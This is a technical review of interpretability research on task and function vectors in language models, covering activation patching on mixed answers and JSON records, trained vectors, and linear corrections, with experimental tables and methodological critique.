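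Function vectors offer a partial check because researchers add them to the hidden state without erasing anything. Li and colleagues built one for each task, using the top 16 heads in the 4B models and up to 80 in the 27B model. On Qwen3 they found the same pattern. The vectors worked mainly at the colon before the answer, and in mixed answers they mostly affected the first subtask. This makes it less likely that overwriting caused the result. However, the check may not be fully independent. Todd and colleagues' original method selects heads by how much they raise the probability of the correct next token, and at the colon that token belongs to the first subtask. If the selection worked the same way here, it would favour heads that help produce the first word.

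Function vectors failed on Gemma 3, so there is no such check for the models the researchers used most. Hidden states in these models also grow in magnitude from layer to layer, and the researchers suspect that the added vector is too weak in later layers unless scaled up.

Work on the previous generation, Gemma 2, makes this plausible. Wang and colleagues got function vectors to work in Gemma 2 models, multiplying each vector by a scaling factor and searching over both factors and layers. According to *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), function vectors have an average length of about 280 in Gemma 2, compared with 16 to 21 in Llama models and 10 to 13 in Mistral, probably because of differences in architecture and normalization. A scaling factor that suits one family could easily be wrong for another. Within Gemma 2, though, longer vectors did not transfer better (the correlations were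 −0.03 and −0.05), so scale may not fully explain the problem. Neither result comes from Gemma 3.

The choice of tasks also limits the findings. An antonym, a capital and a French word are easy to separate, and a comma marks each boundary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language often has no such boundaries, and that it may then be hard to say what counts as a single unit of the task.

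### Why a task might form so late

Li and colleagues offer a conjecture about why so much of the task information ends up at a single colon, but none of their experiments tests it. A model can keep task information in one token's hidden state and let successive layers build on it, or it can use attention to gather the information again from other tokens at several layers. They suggest that the first option may be more stable and easier to learn during training. They also suggest that preparing a task too early, or preparing more of it than the next output needs, may be a disadvantage because it wastes capacity. They acknowledge that some of this may be specific to models trained on natural language.

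Later work on code supports part of this picture. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 coding model a list of two to four subtasks in plain English, such as checking whether a list contains palindromes, and had it implement them in order. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next subtask. When they inserted this output into a separate run and asked the model what operation was under way, its description matched the coming subtask about 60% of the time if the output came from the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time if it came from the indentation of the new line, three tokens before the implementation began. Another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones, so these percentages are somewhat inflated. As in the mixed answers, the next subtask becomes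 readable shortly before the model needs it.

They then tested where this information comes from. They took two prompts that shared their first two subtasks but had different third ones, and supplied the code for the first two. From that point on, they replaced what a larger set of 250 heads could read in the task list with the corresponding contents from the other prompt. In about 94% of cases, the model then wrote the other prompt's third subtask. So the model seems to look up the next subtask in the prompt when it reaches that point in the answer.

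If models do something similar with examples, Li and colleagues' main result follows, because a zero-shot prompt with a patched colon has no examples for the model to go back to at the comma. The comparison isn't exact, because the coding prompts state each subtask in words, whereas the model has to infer the antonym or capital task from examples.

Sen Sharma and colleagues explain the repeated reading by the model's depth. Passing a state from one token to the next takes an attention step, and each step uses a layer. The subtask became readable only after layer 40 of 64, so a state passed from token to token would have run out of layers after 24 steps, but the subtask's trace persisted for well over 30 tokens of code. This argument doesn't extend to a three-word answer. The commas come only a few tokens after the colon and can attend to it directly. In the 27B Gemma model, the best task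 vectors were at layer 29, with at least 30 layers above them. The model had enough depth to use one vector for all three words, so the limit on layers can't explain why the colon vector covered only the first.

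## Filling in a JSON record field by field

A few months before Li and colleagues tested the commas, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, ran the JSON experiment that their result agrees with. They gave Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers, short descriptions of cars and had it turn each one into a record with three named fields:

`{"color":"gray","city":"Vancouver","model":"AMG GT"}`

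The prompt contained seven worked examples, each with a description, an arrow and a record, and the fields were always in this order. The record above comes from a description of a gray Mercedes-Benz AMG GT in Vancouver. The rest of the description covers the car's engine, leather and price.

The record has six output units because the model must write the field names (the keys) as well as the values. Unlike in the antonym–capital–French answer, the model copies each value from the description and doesn't have to recall or translate anything. Each key, such as `"city":"`, also indicates what should come next, which the comma between an antonym and a capital doesn't.

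The JSON record gave a closer look at a problem seen in a much larger set of tasks. Earlier studies of task vectors had used a few dozen simple tasks at most, so Tikhonov and colleagues built QuiteAFew, a collection of 3,096 tasks with 30 input–output pairs each, and had a language model grade the answers from 0 to 10. With a single vector taken at the arrow, Llama-3-8B translated a sentence into French, put "World Cup football results" under sports and turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water". But with a vector for sorting items by type, it only rearranged "Banana, Pen, Shark", and with one for labelling parts of speech, it repeated the sentence. It could do both tasks when it had the examples. Average correctness stayed below 3 out of 10 even at the best layer. The 2026 version of *One Task Vector is not Enough*, from a student workshop at the ACL conference, adds Qwen-3-8B,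 which also handled single transformations but failed on tasks with several steps. The French sentence was twelve words long, so length alone doesn't explain the failures.

### Every hidden state at every step

To find out which hidden states could guide each part of the record, Tikhonov and colleagues took the last of the seven examples, a green car in Berlin whose model name was F8. They saved the layer-15 hidden states of its 15 tokens from the arrow to the closing brace. Then they gave the model the description of the gray Mercedes with no examples. At each of 16 steps, they tried each saved state in turn, overwriting the hidden state of the latest token with it and noting whether the model predicted the correct next token.

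The results form a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each step, a column for each saved state and a last column for the model without a patch. These are the rows in which the model has to start something new. (The characters `":"` between a key and its value are a single token, as are `","` and `{"`.)

| Latest token | Correct next token | Saved state that gave it | Without a patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
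| arrow | `{"` | none | wrong |
| `{"` | color | `{"` | wrong |
| first `":"` | gray | first `":"` | wrong |
| first `","` | city | first `","` | wrong |
| second `":"` | V (of Vancouver) | second `":"` | correct |
| second `","` | model | second `","` | wrong |
| third `":"` | AM (of AMG GT) | third `":"` | correct |

Of the nine ways to pair a saved colon with a colon in the new record, only the three matching pairs gave the correct value. The colon is the same token in all nine, so the difference must lie in what its hidden state has picked up from the text before it. Steps that only continued the format depended less on a match. For example, the saved state of any of the three keys produced the colon after "color".

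The model must have had the correct record so far in its context at every step. Otherwise the rows couldn't continue past `{"`, where the unpatched model already goes wrong. The model therefore has a growing piece of a correct record to learn from.

That help makes part of the grid weaker evidence. The unpatched model already got the city and the model name right, so the matching colon states only left those two answers intact. Patching restored only the colour. The grid also comes from a single pair of cars, and the larger test that followed used only matching states, so the evidence that one field's colon can't stand in for another's is limited to the six zeros in the grid.

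### One hundred pairs

For the larger test, Tikhonov and colleagues used 100 pairs, each made up of a few-shot prompt and a new car. They compared no intervention, the classic task vector (taken from the arrow and patched in there), and sub-task vectors. The sub-task vector for a value was the hidden state of the matching colon. For a key, it was the hidden state of the opening brace or the matching comma. The scores are the mean probability the model gave to the correct token.

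| Correct token | No intervention | Classic vector | Sub-task vector | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| color (key) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| the car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| city (key) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| the car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| model (key) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| the car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

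Tikhonov and colleagues don't give the probabilities for ordinary few-shot runs, so the recovery measure from earlier can't be computed exactly. The last column assumes a few-shot probability of 1, which gives (R − Z) / (1 − Z). Since the actual probability can't be higher than 1, true recovery would be at least this large. With 100 pairs, the standard error of a mean probability is at most about 0.05, so the difference between 0.54 and 0.55 is meaningless, but the gains from the sub-task vectors are far too large to be chance.

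Without any patch, the model was much better at the city and the model name than at the colour. Tikhonov and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the part of the record that was already filled in. One finished field is enough to show that values come straight from the description. The colour field has no such precedent, and JSON files often store colours as numerical codes. For the model name, "Mercedes" is an obvious alternative, and only the examples show that this field leaves out the maker. If the unpatched model does worse because it lacks this information about the format, some of the gain from the colon states comes from supplying it, since the model can evidently find a city in a description without the patch.

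### Keys are weaker evidence than values

The two largest gains in raw probability are for the keys "color" and "city", which are the same in every record. Because "color" follows `{"` in all seven examples and in the new record, a hidden state that held only the prediction "color" would do as well as one that held a task.

Hidden states can carry upcoming words in this way. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) inserted single hidden states from GPT-J into unrelated prompts. A state from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, might make the model write "New York City" after a prompt about something else. With an artificial prompt trained for the purpose, the model gave the token after next correctly in more than 48% of cases, against about 20% for a baseline that used only which tokens tend to follow each other. Ordinary prompts worked much less well. Restoring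 a key should be easier, because the key is the next token.

However, a stored next word doesn't explain why the key "model" came back with a probability of only 0.42 when "color" reached 0.81.

This explanation fails for the values. In the example, "green" comes after the first colon, but when the researchers moved that colon's hidden state to the new record, the model wrote "gray". At layer 15 the state seems to hold something like "the car's colour goes here", and the layers above look up the colour in the new description.

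Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, found the same division of labour in 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Many of their prompts combined a short story with a question, such as which city the story takes place in. They took the hidden state of the last token in one prompt and patched it into another prompt, which could have a different story and a different question. In Pythia 2.8B, the result depended on the layer:

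- Before layer 13, the patch changed nothing.
- At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story.
- After layer 27, it mostly gave the answer to the first prompt, as if it had never seen the second story.

The middle result held up across tasks. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the model kept at least 70% of its usual probability for the correct answer when patched at the best layer. On one question-answering task, the effect appeared between 40 and 80% of the way up every model that could do the task, a range that includes layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. If the same explanation holds for the car records, patching the colon at a much higher layer should bring back "green", which would be easy to test.

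Variengien and Winsor also recorded which answer appeared after each patch. The JSON grid loses this useful information because it records only whether the next token was correct. If the city colon's state, placed where the colour belongs, made the model write "Vancouver", that would be strong evidence that the state carries the task of naming the city. We would learn very little from nonsense, but the grid would show a zero in both cases.

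Even with better records, each "task" here would be fairly simple, because the model only has to pick a word out of a description, with the field's name right next to the gap. Finding the antonym of "upper", by contrast, means producing a word that the query doesn't contain. This may partly explain why the sub-task vectors reach 0.61 to 0.93 on the values, while Li and colleagues restored only 20 to 46% of next outputs at the commas. The two results also come from different models, and one is a mean probability while the other is an exact-match score, so the size of the difference shouldn't be given much weight.

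### The arrow comes before a brace

The classic vector changed none of the six probabilities by more than 0.01. Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that a single vector may be missing critical information about the task, rather than containing all of it in a noisy form.

But the token after the arrow is always the opening brace, so at the arrow the model doesn't yet need any information about colours or cities. The JSON test scores the classic vector only on later tokens. This leaves out the token right after the arrow, where the mixed answers of Li and colleagues suggest the vector had the best chance. The test does score each sub-task vector on the very next token. A vector that affects only the next token would therefore look useless as a classic vector and excellent as a sub-task vector.

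The grid does include the brace, but the arrow's own state did not produce it. This would be odd even for a vector that carries only the next token, but the cause may be technical. The rows for the opening and closing braces are the only two with no successes, even from the unpatched model. This could happen if the model wrote the brace as a slightly different token from the one the researchers counted as correct.

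In the 2025 preprint, Tikhonov and colleagues remark that the first "real" task vector was at the opening brace, not at the arrow. In the 2026 version, they drop this remark and make the more general point that the decisive states appear close to where the model needs them. If the remark is right, the brace state is a fairer single vector to test than the arrow state. The test would be to patch it in once, at the brace, and measure all six probabilities. The grid instead moves the brace state to the later tokens, where it fails.

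The choice of layer may also have put the classic vector at a disadvantage. Layer 15 was the best layer on average over 1,000 tasks from the wider dataset, whereas Li and colleagues searched for a layer for each task. An arrow vector for car records might work better at another layer.

The record results also come from Llama-3-8B alone, which the preprint lists as a limitation. The 2026 version no longer lists this and describes its findings as holding in both model families, but it repeats the preprint's JSON figures unchanged, and its new Qwen-3-8B results concern the wider dataset. The car descriptions, which the researchers generated for this purpose, also don't tell us much about records in general.

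### What shuffling the fields would show

The city is always the second field, so the hidden state at the second colon could encode either "the city goes here" or "the second value goes here". No experiment with a fixed field order can distinguish the two.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) separated similar explanations in a simpler setting. They gave nine models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves what. They designed pairs of prompts so that a patched hidden state would lead to one answer if it carried a position in the list, another if it carried the name in the question, and a third if it pointed directly at the answer. All three affected the models' answers. In lists of 20 groups with three linked items each, position decided the answer near the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of outputs in Gemma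 2 2B. Earlier work had found that position explains the behaviour well in lists of two or three groups. A record with three fields is about as short, so position is a serious candidate there too, although a place in a list the model is reading isn't quite the same as a place in an answer it is writing.

The same kind of test would work for the car records. Take the second colon's state from the usual prompt, where the order is color, city, model. Then put it into a new record with the order model, color, city. If the car is the gray one in Vancouver, the three likeliest accounts make different predictions:

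| What the patched state carries | Placed after "color" (second field) | Placed after "city" (third field) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Give the city" | Vancouver | Vancouver |
| "Give the second value" | gray | gray |
| "Give the value for the key just written" | gray | Vancouver |

The existing grid is evidence against the last account. If that account were true, the state from the colon after "city" would have produced the right colour when placed after "color", but it didn't. The choice between the other two accounts is still open.

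Shuffling the fields within the seven examples would also make the keys more informative. If every order is equally common, the best possible guess is right a third of the time for the first key and half the time for the second. The third key is always predictable, but only by working out which field is missing. Researchers could take the comma state before the third key of an example that ends with "model" and patch it into a record that still lacks "city". If the model then writes "model", the state carried a specific word. If it writes "city", the state carried something closer to a rule, and the keys would be as good evidence as the values.

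## Training one vector for several tasks or several steps

In Li and colleagues' mixed answers, the vector extracted from the colon restored little beyond the first word. This shows what the model stored there, but one position might be able to hold more. Researchers can test this by training a vector directly. They freeze the model's weights, put a vector of arbitrary numbers into one hidden state, and adjust the numbers by gradient descent until the model gives the right answers. If this succeeds, a vector with the desired effect exists, whether or not the model would form it from examples.

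### Nine tasks in one vector

In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) mostly study how to compress a written instruction, such as a request for the capital of a country, into one vector. They take a weighted sum of the instruction's hidden states at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and patch it in at layer 2, on a placeholder token that replaces the instruction. On eight simple tasks, with each vector covering one task, this gave 85.4% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for the full instruction and 34.0% for the placeholder alone.

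In an appendix, they trained the vector itself on k randomly chosen tasks at once. The model's input was then the placeholder, with the vector in it, and a query such as "Task 3: Greece". They found no measurable loss of accuracy up to nine tasks, the most they tried, in either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They report this only in a chart averaged over five runs, so a loss of a few points could be hard to see.

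A single vector can probably handle nine tasks easily. The model can already name capitals and antonyms, so the vector mainly has to specify which number stands for which task. The paper's collection has eleven tasks, and assigning nine of them to nine numbers takes about 24 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 11 × 10 × … × 3). Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained one input vector for each of a set of book passages and had Llama-3.1-8B reproduce the passage from it. They estimate that such a vector supplied nearly 4,900 bits that the model could not have predicted by itself. Pointing a model to a task may well take more than the minimum number of bits, but a vector can hold far more than that minimum.

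The scoring is also lenient. For these tasks, Ardoin and colleagues count an answer as correct if the target appears anywhere in the continuation, which can run to 20 tokens. A model could therefore list a country's capital, continent and currency and still be marked correct, though this probably didn't happen much because training rewards giving the target straight away. The task number is also sometimes redundant. The title of a painting already suggests that the answer is a painter, whereas a country could be the input for any of four tasks in the collection.

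### Capacity and sequencing

Write v for the vector, T for the model and f_i for the i-th task. The numbered queries test whether some v gives

T(v, i, x) = f_i(x) for every i from 1 to k

The antonym–capital–French answer needs something else:

T(v, x_1 … x_n, y_1 … y_(i−1)) = f_i(x_i)

In the first equation, i is part of the input, so the question is one of capacity. The second equation raises a question of sequencing, because the model has to work out from the words it has already written that the second word is due, that it should be a capital, and that "Greece" is the word to use. Each numbered query also requires only one answer, so no earlier answer can cause an error in the next one.

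The appendix therefore makes it unlikely that the colon vector fails because three tasks don't fit into one hidden state. The model may not put the later tasks there, or it may store some trace of them that it can't use at the right moment. Ardoin and colleagues point out that their test measures both what the vector holds and how well the model can recover it. Since the test succeeded, both must have been good enough for numbered queries, but this is little evidence of how well the model would recover the second task without a number.

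There is some evidence that a single vector can control a long sequence, at least when the text is fixed. Kuratov and colleagues recovered up to 1,568 tokens from one vector, but they required only 99% of tokens to be right and supplied the correct earlier text at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that a vector can meet this standard and still fail completely when the earlier text isn't supplied. In one set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.1% of tokens right with the earlier text supplied but only 0.4% when it wrote freely, because it always missed the first two tokens. They then trained the vector on one token, then two, and so on, adding the next token only once the model reproduced all the previous ones. With this method, the model wrote an average of 1,438 tokens without a mistake.

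So a single vector can influence more than the first word. But each of these vectors holds one particular text, not a rule the model can apply to new inputs. A vector that produces "lower, Athens, artistes" this way would be useless for a query about France.

Ardoin and colleagues didn't try the obvious experiment, which is to train one vector on many antonym–capital–French answers, counting errors on all three words, and then test it on new queries. If it worked, one position would be enough to run the sequence, and the limit would lie in what models form from examples. An intermediate version would keep their numbers but ask for three answers in one reply. The model would still have to move from one task to the next, but it could tell from the numbers which task is due.

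Even if a vector trained on mixed answers succeeded, the result would need careful interpretation. Tarasov and colleagues found that placing their trained vectors before multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy, even when the original text was also included. When the model had to write its answers, it lost nearly all its ability. They conclude that such vectors steer the model in a brittle way and don't store meaning it can use flexibly. The vector could also work through a mechanism that the model never uses in ordinary few-shot runs.

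### Trained vectors at other tokens

Li and colleagues found that patching tokens before the answer colon restored almost nothing on most tasks. This could mean that the model can't use a task vector there, or only that it doesn't put one there. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, provide evidence for the second reading. Their learned task vector θ is a vector that they add to a hidden state and train to minimize

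−log p(y | x, θ)

where x is a zero-shot query and y its correct answer. They tested it on seven tasks, including antonyms and capitals, and compared it with extracted task vectors and function vectors in the same places. These are the average accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

| Where the vectors go | Extracted task vector | Function vector | Learned task vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
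| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |

Few-shot accuracy was just under 80%. A learned vector nearly matched this at the fourth token, which in a longer prompt comes well before the end of the query, while the extracted vectors were useless there. Later tokens can evidently pick up a task from an early position if it is put there in the right form.

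The other rows are weaker evidence of what one vector can do, because Yang and colleagues train a separate vector for each place, which means five vectors for five tokens. They suspect that the drop in the last row comes from overfitting on the three simplest tasks.

The comparison also favours the learned vectors. For antonyms, training used 240 labelled pairs, with another 160 to decide when to stop, whereas the extracted vectors came from prompts with eight examples. Fixing the layer at 16 further disadvantages the extracted vectors, since Hendel and colleagues had searched for the best layer. These differences matter little for whether a working vector can exist at the fourth token, but they make the size of the gaps less reliable.

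It is less clear what a learned vector contains. Yang and colleagues trained one on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, then applied it to the other six tasks. It scored between 0 and 1.3% on five of them and 46.2% on the sixth, which shares the answers "true" and "false". They interpret this as partial transfer between tasks with the same answer words. But guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the vector may have carried over only the choice of answer words. A vector that mainly promotes one set of words would be a poor fit for a mixed answer, where the suitable words change at every comma.

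They also added an English–French vector to a masculine–feminine one, and the sum turned "actor" into "actrice" more reliably than few-shot examples did. Both operations apply to the same word, so the model doesn't have to put them in order.

### Correcting the first step or every step

Instead of relying on one vector for the whole answer, one can correct the model each time it writes a token. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compared the two approaches. Their method is called the Linear Task Vector, though it is really a rule for computing vectors. Let h be the last token's hidden state at the final layer in a zero-shot run, and h′ the same hidden state when the prompt includes examples. They look for a matrix W such that

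h + W h ≈ h′

and estimate it by regression from 256 queries, which don't need correct answers attached. The added vector W h changes with the query. At the final layer it has to, because all the model does from there is multiply by a fixed matrix to get a score for each possible next token. A constant vector would raise the score of "Athens" by the same amount for every country. On eight classification tasks with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a constant vector reached 55.7%, below the zero-shot average of 63.5%, while W reached 75.2%.

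For longer answers, researchers must choose which steps supply the data for W and at which steps the model receives the correction. Kwon and colleagues tried all four combinations on English–French translation, summarization and mathematical word problems, again with LLaMA-3.1-8B. The translation score (BLEU) measures overlap with a reference translation in short word sequences, and the summary score (ROUGE-1) measures overlap in single words. The maths score is the percentage of correct answers.

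| Steps used to fit W | Steps corrected | Translation | Summaries | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot, no correction | – | 28.35 | 22.89 | 22.33 |
| First | First | 30.46 | 26.01 | 20.44 |
| All | First | 30.11 | 25.81 | 20.44 |
| All | All | 29.90 | 25.85 | 28.56 |
| First | All | 17.17 | 20.99 | 1.56 |
| Few-shot, no correction | – | 35.68 | 36.12 | 49.67 |

Even the best variant for each task closed only 23 to 29% of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot.

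When only the first step is corrected, any gain must come from a better first token, because the correction is added after the last attention layer and later tokens can't attend to it. This still raised scores by 2.1 points in translation and 3.1 in summaries. That fits the suspicion that, in Li and colleagues' repeated and list tasks, the text already written guides much of the later output. Correcting the first step wasn't enough for maths, where only fitting and correcting at all steps beat zero-shot.

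The combination of fitting at the first step and correcting at every step did worse than no correction on all three tasks. The regression itself suggests why. Its solution can be written as

W h = Σ_j c_j(h) (h′_j − h_j)

where j runs over the hidden states used for fitting and the weights c_j depend on how h compares with them. If all of those come from the first step, the model gets some blend of first-step corrections at the twentieth step too. In translation, that could mean a push towards words that open a French sentence. Correcting at every step isn't harmful in itself, since W fitted on all steps improved all three scores.

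The steps therefore seem to need different corrections even when the task stays the same. One matrix can partly provide them because, unlike a single vector used for the whole answer, it computes a new vector from the current hidden state at each step.

The drops in translation and maths are too large to be noise. The drop in summaries is less certain, at only 1.9 points with a standard deviation of 0.9 over three runs. Errors carried over from earlier steps probably also contribute to the drop in maths.

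Another result from Kwon and colleagues seems to point the other way. When the model wrote a number token by token, they reused W at every step, apparently after fitting it only at the first, and got a lower error than with any other kind of task vector they tried. But their mean squared error on linear functions was 5.13, compared with 3.97 for few-shot prompts and about 6 for always answering zero, so the correction didn't help much, though it may have done little harm.

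These results complicate the comparison between colon and comma vectors in mixed answers. If hidden states need to differ between steps of a single translation, a colon vector might fail at a comma partly because it comes from the wrong step, not only because it encodes the wrong task. This effect should be strongest at the final layer, where a correction has to favour particular next tokens, but Li and colleagues patched at earlier layers. Their three-antonym prompts could help settle the question. If the colon vector from one such prompt works when patched in at the commas of another three-antonym answer, the difference between steps probably isn't why it fails in mixed answers.

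## When one vector fails even for a single answer

A single vector can fail even when the whole answer is one word or one digit, so the length of mixed answers may not be why the colon vector fails on them.

### Mappings that run both ways

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that a task vector acts like one worked example, combined from the examples in the prompt. In the 2025 version, the combination is a weighted sum. The 2026 conference version more loosely calls the vector a single example distilled from the originals.

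The argument starts from a simplified transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the step that normally turns attention scores into weights. Apart from constants, one layer of such a model predicts the output for a query x from examples (x_1, y_1) to (x_n, y_n) as

ŷ = Σ_i y_i (x_i · x)

Each example's output counts in proportion to how closely its input matches the query. If one blended example (x̄, ȳ) takes the place of all the others, this becomes

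ŷ = ȳ (x̄ · x)

The bracket is now a single number, so the prediction always points along ȳ, whatever the query.

Blending the examples into one vector causes trouble when a prompt mixes "hello → bonjour" with "bonjour → hello", and the language of the query decides which way to translate. Suppose "hello" is (1, 0) and "bonjour" is (0, 1). With the two examples kept separate, the formula translates both words correctly. With an equal blend, the average input and the average output are both (½, ½), so either query gives (¼, ¼), an equal mix of the two words. Unequal weights don't fix this. For example, with all the weight on the first example, "hello" gives "bonjour", but "bonjour" gives (0, 0).

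A blended example can handle both directions only if y = x or y = −x. Both outputs must lie along ȳ, so y = cx for some number c, and a trip there and back requires c² = 1. Copying a word satisfies y = x, and the researchers treat antonyms as the case y = −x. They then tested LLaMA 7B with ten examples per prompt:

| Pair | One way, vector | Other way, vector | Both ways, few-shot | Both ways, vector |
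| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, A | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| hello, bonjour | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| go, going | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| go, went | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| dog, dogs | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| happy, sad | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| A, A (copying) | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The letter task gives the clearest evidence. The model's few-shot accuracy was perfect, but with the vector it often gave the right letter in the wrong case. The French and past-tense tasks are weaker evidence because the model also did poorly on them with all ten examples in the prompt.

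Taken literally, though, the theory rules out too much. If every prediction pointed in one direction, a task vector couldn't give Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan, yet vectors for capitals work well. A real model already has the capitals in its weights, so the vector only has to select the relation. Ardoin and colleagues' nine-task vector also shows that one hidden state can support a choice that depends on the query. And one vector may still work for antonyms because "give the opposite" is the right instruction in both directions.

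The failures may have a simpler cause. The prompt that supplies the vector itself ends in a query. If that query is "hello", the last arrow may encode "translate into French" rather than "switch languages", since the next word depends only on translating into French. On a random mix of English and French queries, such a vector would be right about half as often as a one-way vector, which roughly matches the last column. Sorting the errors by the language of the original query would test this.

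### A vector at every arrow

If one vector acts as one example, several vectors should act as several examples. The researchers therefore kept one to four real examples in the prompt and patched a vector into every arrow, including those inside the examples. Each vector came from its own ten-example prompt. These are the accuracies on the two-way tasks for LLaMA 13B, in per cent:

| Examples left in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vector at every arrow |
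| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.3 | 50.7 | – |
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

The extra vectors added 1.3 to 2.1 points, with standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.2 over five trials. In Pythia 12B the gain was under one point each time. On one-way translation in LLaMA 13B, the extra vectors slightly lowered accuracy with one, two or three examples. The comparison also favours the extra vectors, because with four examples in the prompt, the five vectors draw on 50 further examples and the single vector draws on only ten. Adding examples to the prompt helped much more, as going from none to four raised accuracy by almost 20 points with a vector at the last arrow throughout.

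The researchers suggest that the last arrow matters most because only it can attend to the entire prompt. Work on another model, Gemma 2 2B, also indicates that the earlier arrows contribute little. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information from the examples travels through the model on five simple tasks, including capitals. They cut the connection from one token to another by replacing what the second could attend to with material from a prompt of random words. Cutting the connections through the separators inside and between the examples did little harm.

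The important connections ran from each example's input to its output, and from the outputs to the last separator. With only these connections and the one from the query to the last separator, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitals and on capitalising words. When the researchers restored some connections between examples, the model kept at least 90% of its accuracy on every task with ten examples. The examples first influence one another in the lower layers, and the result then reaches the last separator mostly in the middle and upper layers.

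It seems to gather information about the task rather than the particular words. When Bakalova and colleagues substituted the outputs of other valid examples of the same task, accuracy held up. This helps explain why a hidden state from the last separator transfers so well to new queries. It also suggests looking at the answers in the examples when that hidden state isn't enough.

### A rule that no single example shows

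*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts such as "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is", where the answer is 0 for strings of up to five characters and 1 for longer ones. No single example can show this rule. "Cat is 0", for instance, fits any cut-off above three letters and many rules unrelated to length.

They patched in two ways. In the first, they took the usual task vector from the last "is" and put it into a zero-shot prompt. In the second, they took the hidden state of the answer token in every example, which they call a local task vector. They put these states into a prompt with the same number of different examples, whose answers were random. The sorting rules had eight examples and the other tasks four. These are the accuracies for LLaMA 7B at the best layer:

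| Task | Few-shot | One vector | One vector, averaged over prompts | Local vectors at all example answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length, strings of a and b | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Length, random characters | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Digit of 5 or more | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Capital | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

On the two length rules, a vector from one prompt left accuracy near the 0.50 expected from guessing. Patching every example's answer raised it to about 0.65, around half of the improvement over guessing that the real examples give. For strings of a and b, a single averaged vector did almost as well as patching every answer.

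The comparison also favours the local vectors because they are patched into a prompt with random answers, which still shows the model that answers are zeros and ones. The zero-shot prompt doesn't show this. Zheng and colleagues report that after the failed single-vector patches, the model often produced something other than 0 or 1, which they counted as wrong. Part of the gap may therefore come from the lack of labels in the zero-shot prompt. A fairer test would patch the last "is" in the same random-answer prompt.

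Their erasure test avoids this problem. They set the hidden states of the example answers to zero, a few at a time, in an otherwise normal few-shot prompt. Accuracy on capitals held until they had erased all the answers, but accuracy on the length rule fell gradually. One would expect this if each capital example shows the entire task while each string shows only part of the rule.

The local vectors also change from layer to layer. In the early layers, removing the directions that encode string length ruined performance, but from around layer 13, removing them had little effect. By then the answer tokens seem to encode something closer to the rule than to the length.

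Zheng and colleagues propose that local vectors for a task like capitals become alike and merge into a single vector, whereas those for a sorting rule stay different and lose information when averaged. One of their results fits this poorly. When they averaged the local vectors within a prompt and put the average at every example answer, accuracy fell to 0.00 on capitals but stayed at 0.66 on strings of a and b. Perhaps the average of several cities' hidden states doesn't resemble any usable answer, while the average for two labels still resembles a label.

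Results from other models are mixed too. In LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, local vectors beat the better single vector on strings of a and b by 0.07. The averaged single vector did better in Vicuna 7B on the digit rule (0.78 against 0.66) and in Pythia 12B on strings of a and b (0.72 against 0.59). Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of vector works consistently.

Local vectors all contribute to the same output, unlike the sub-task vectors that Tikhonov and colleagues found in the car records. Zheng and colleagues also tested two tasks with longer outputs on LLaMA 3 8B. Local vectors scored 0.81 on translating short phrases, compared with 0.79 for the single vector. On adding two numbers, they scored 0.61, compared with 0.50. With 100 queries per task, even the larger difference could be due to chance.

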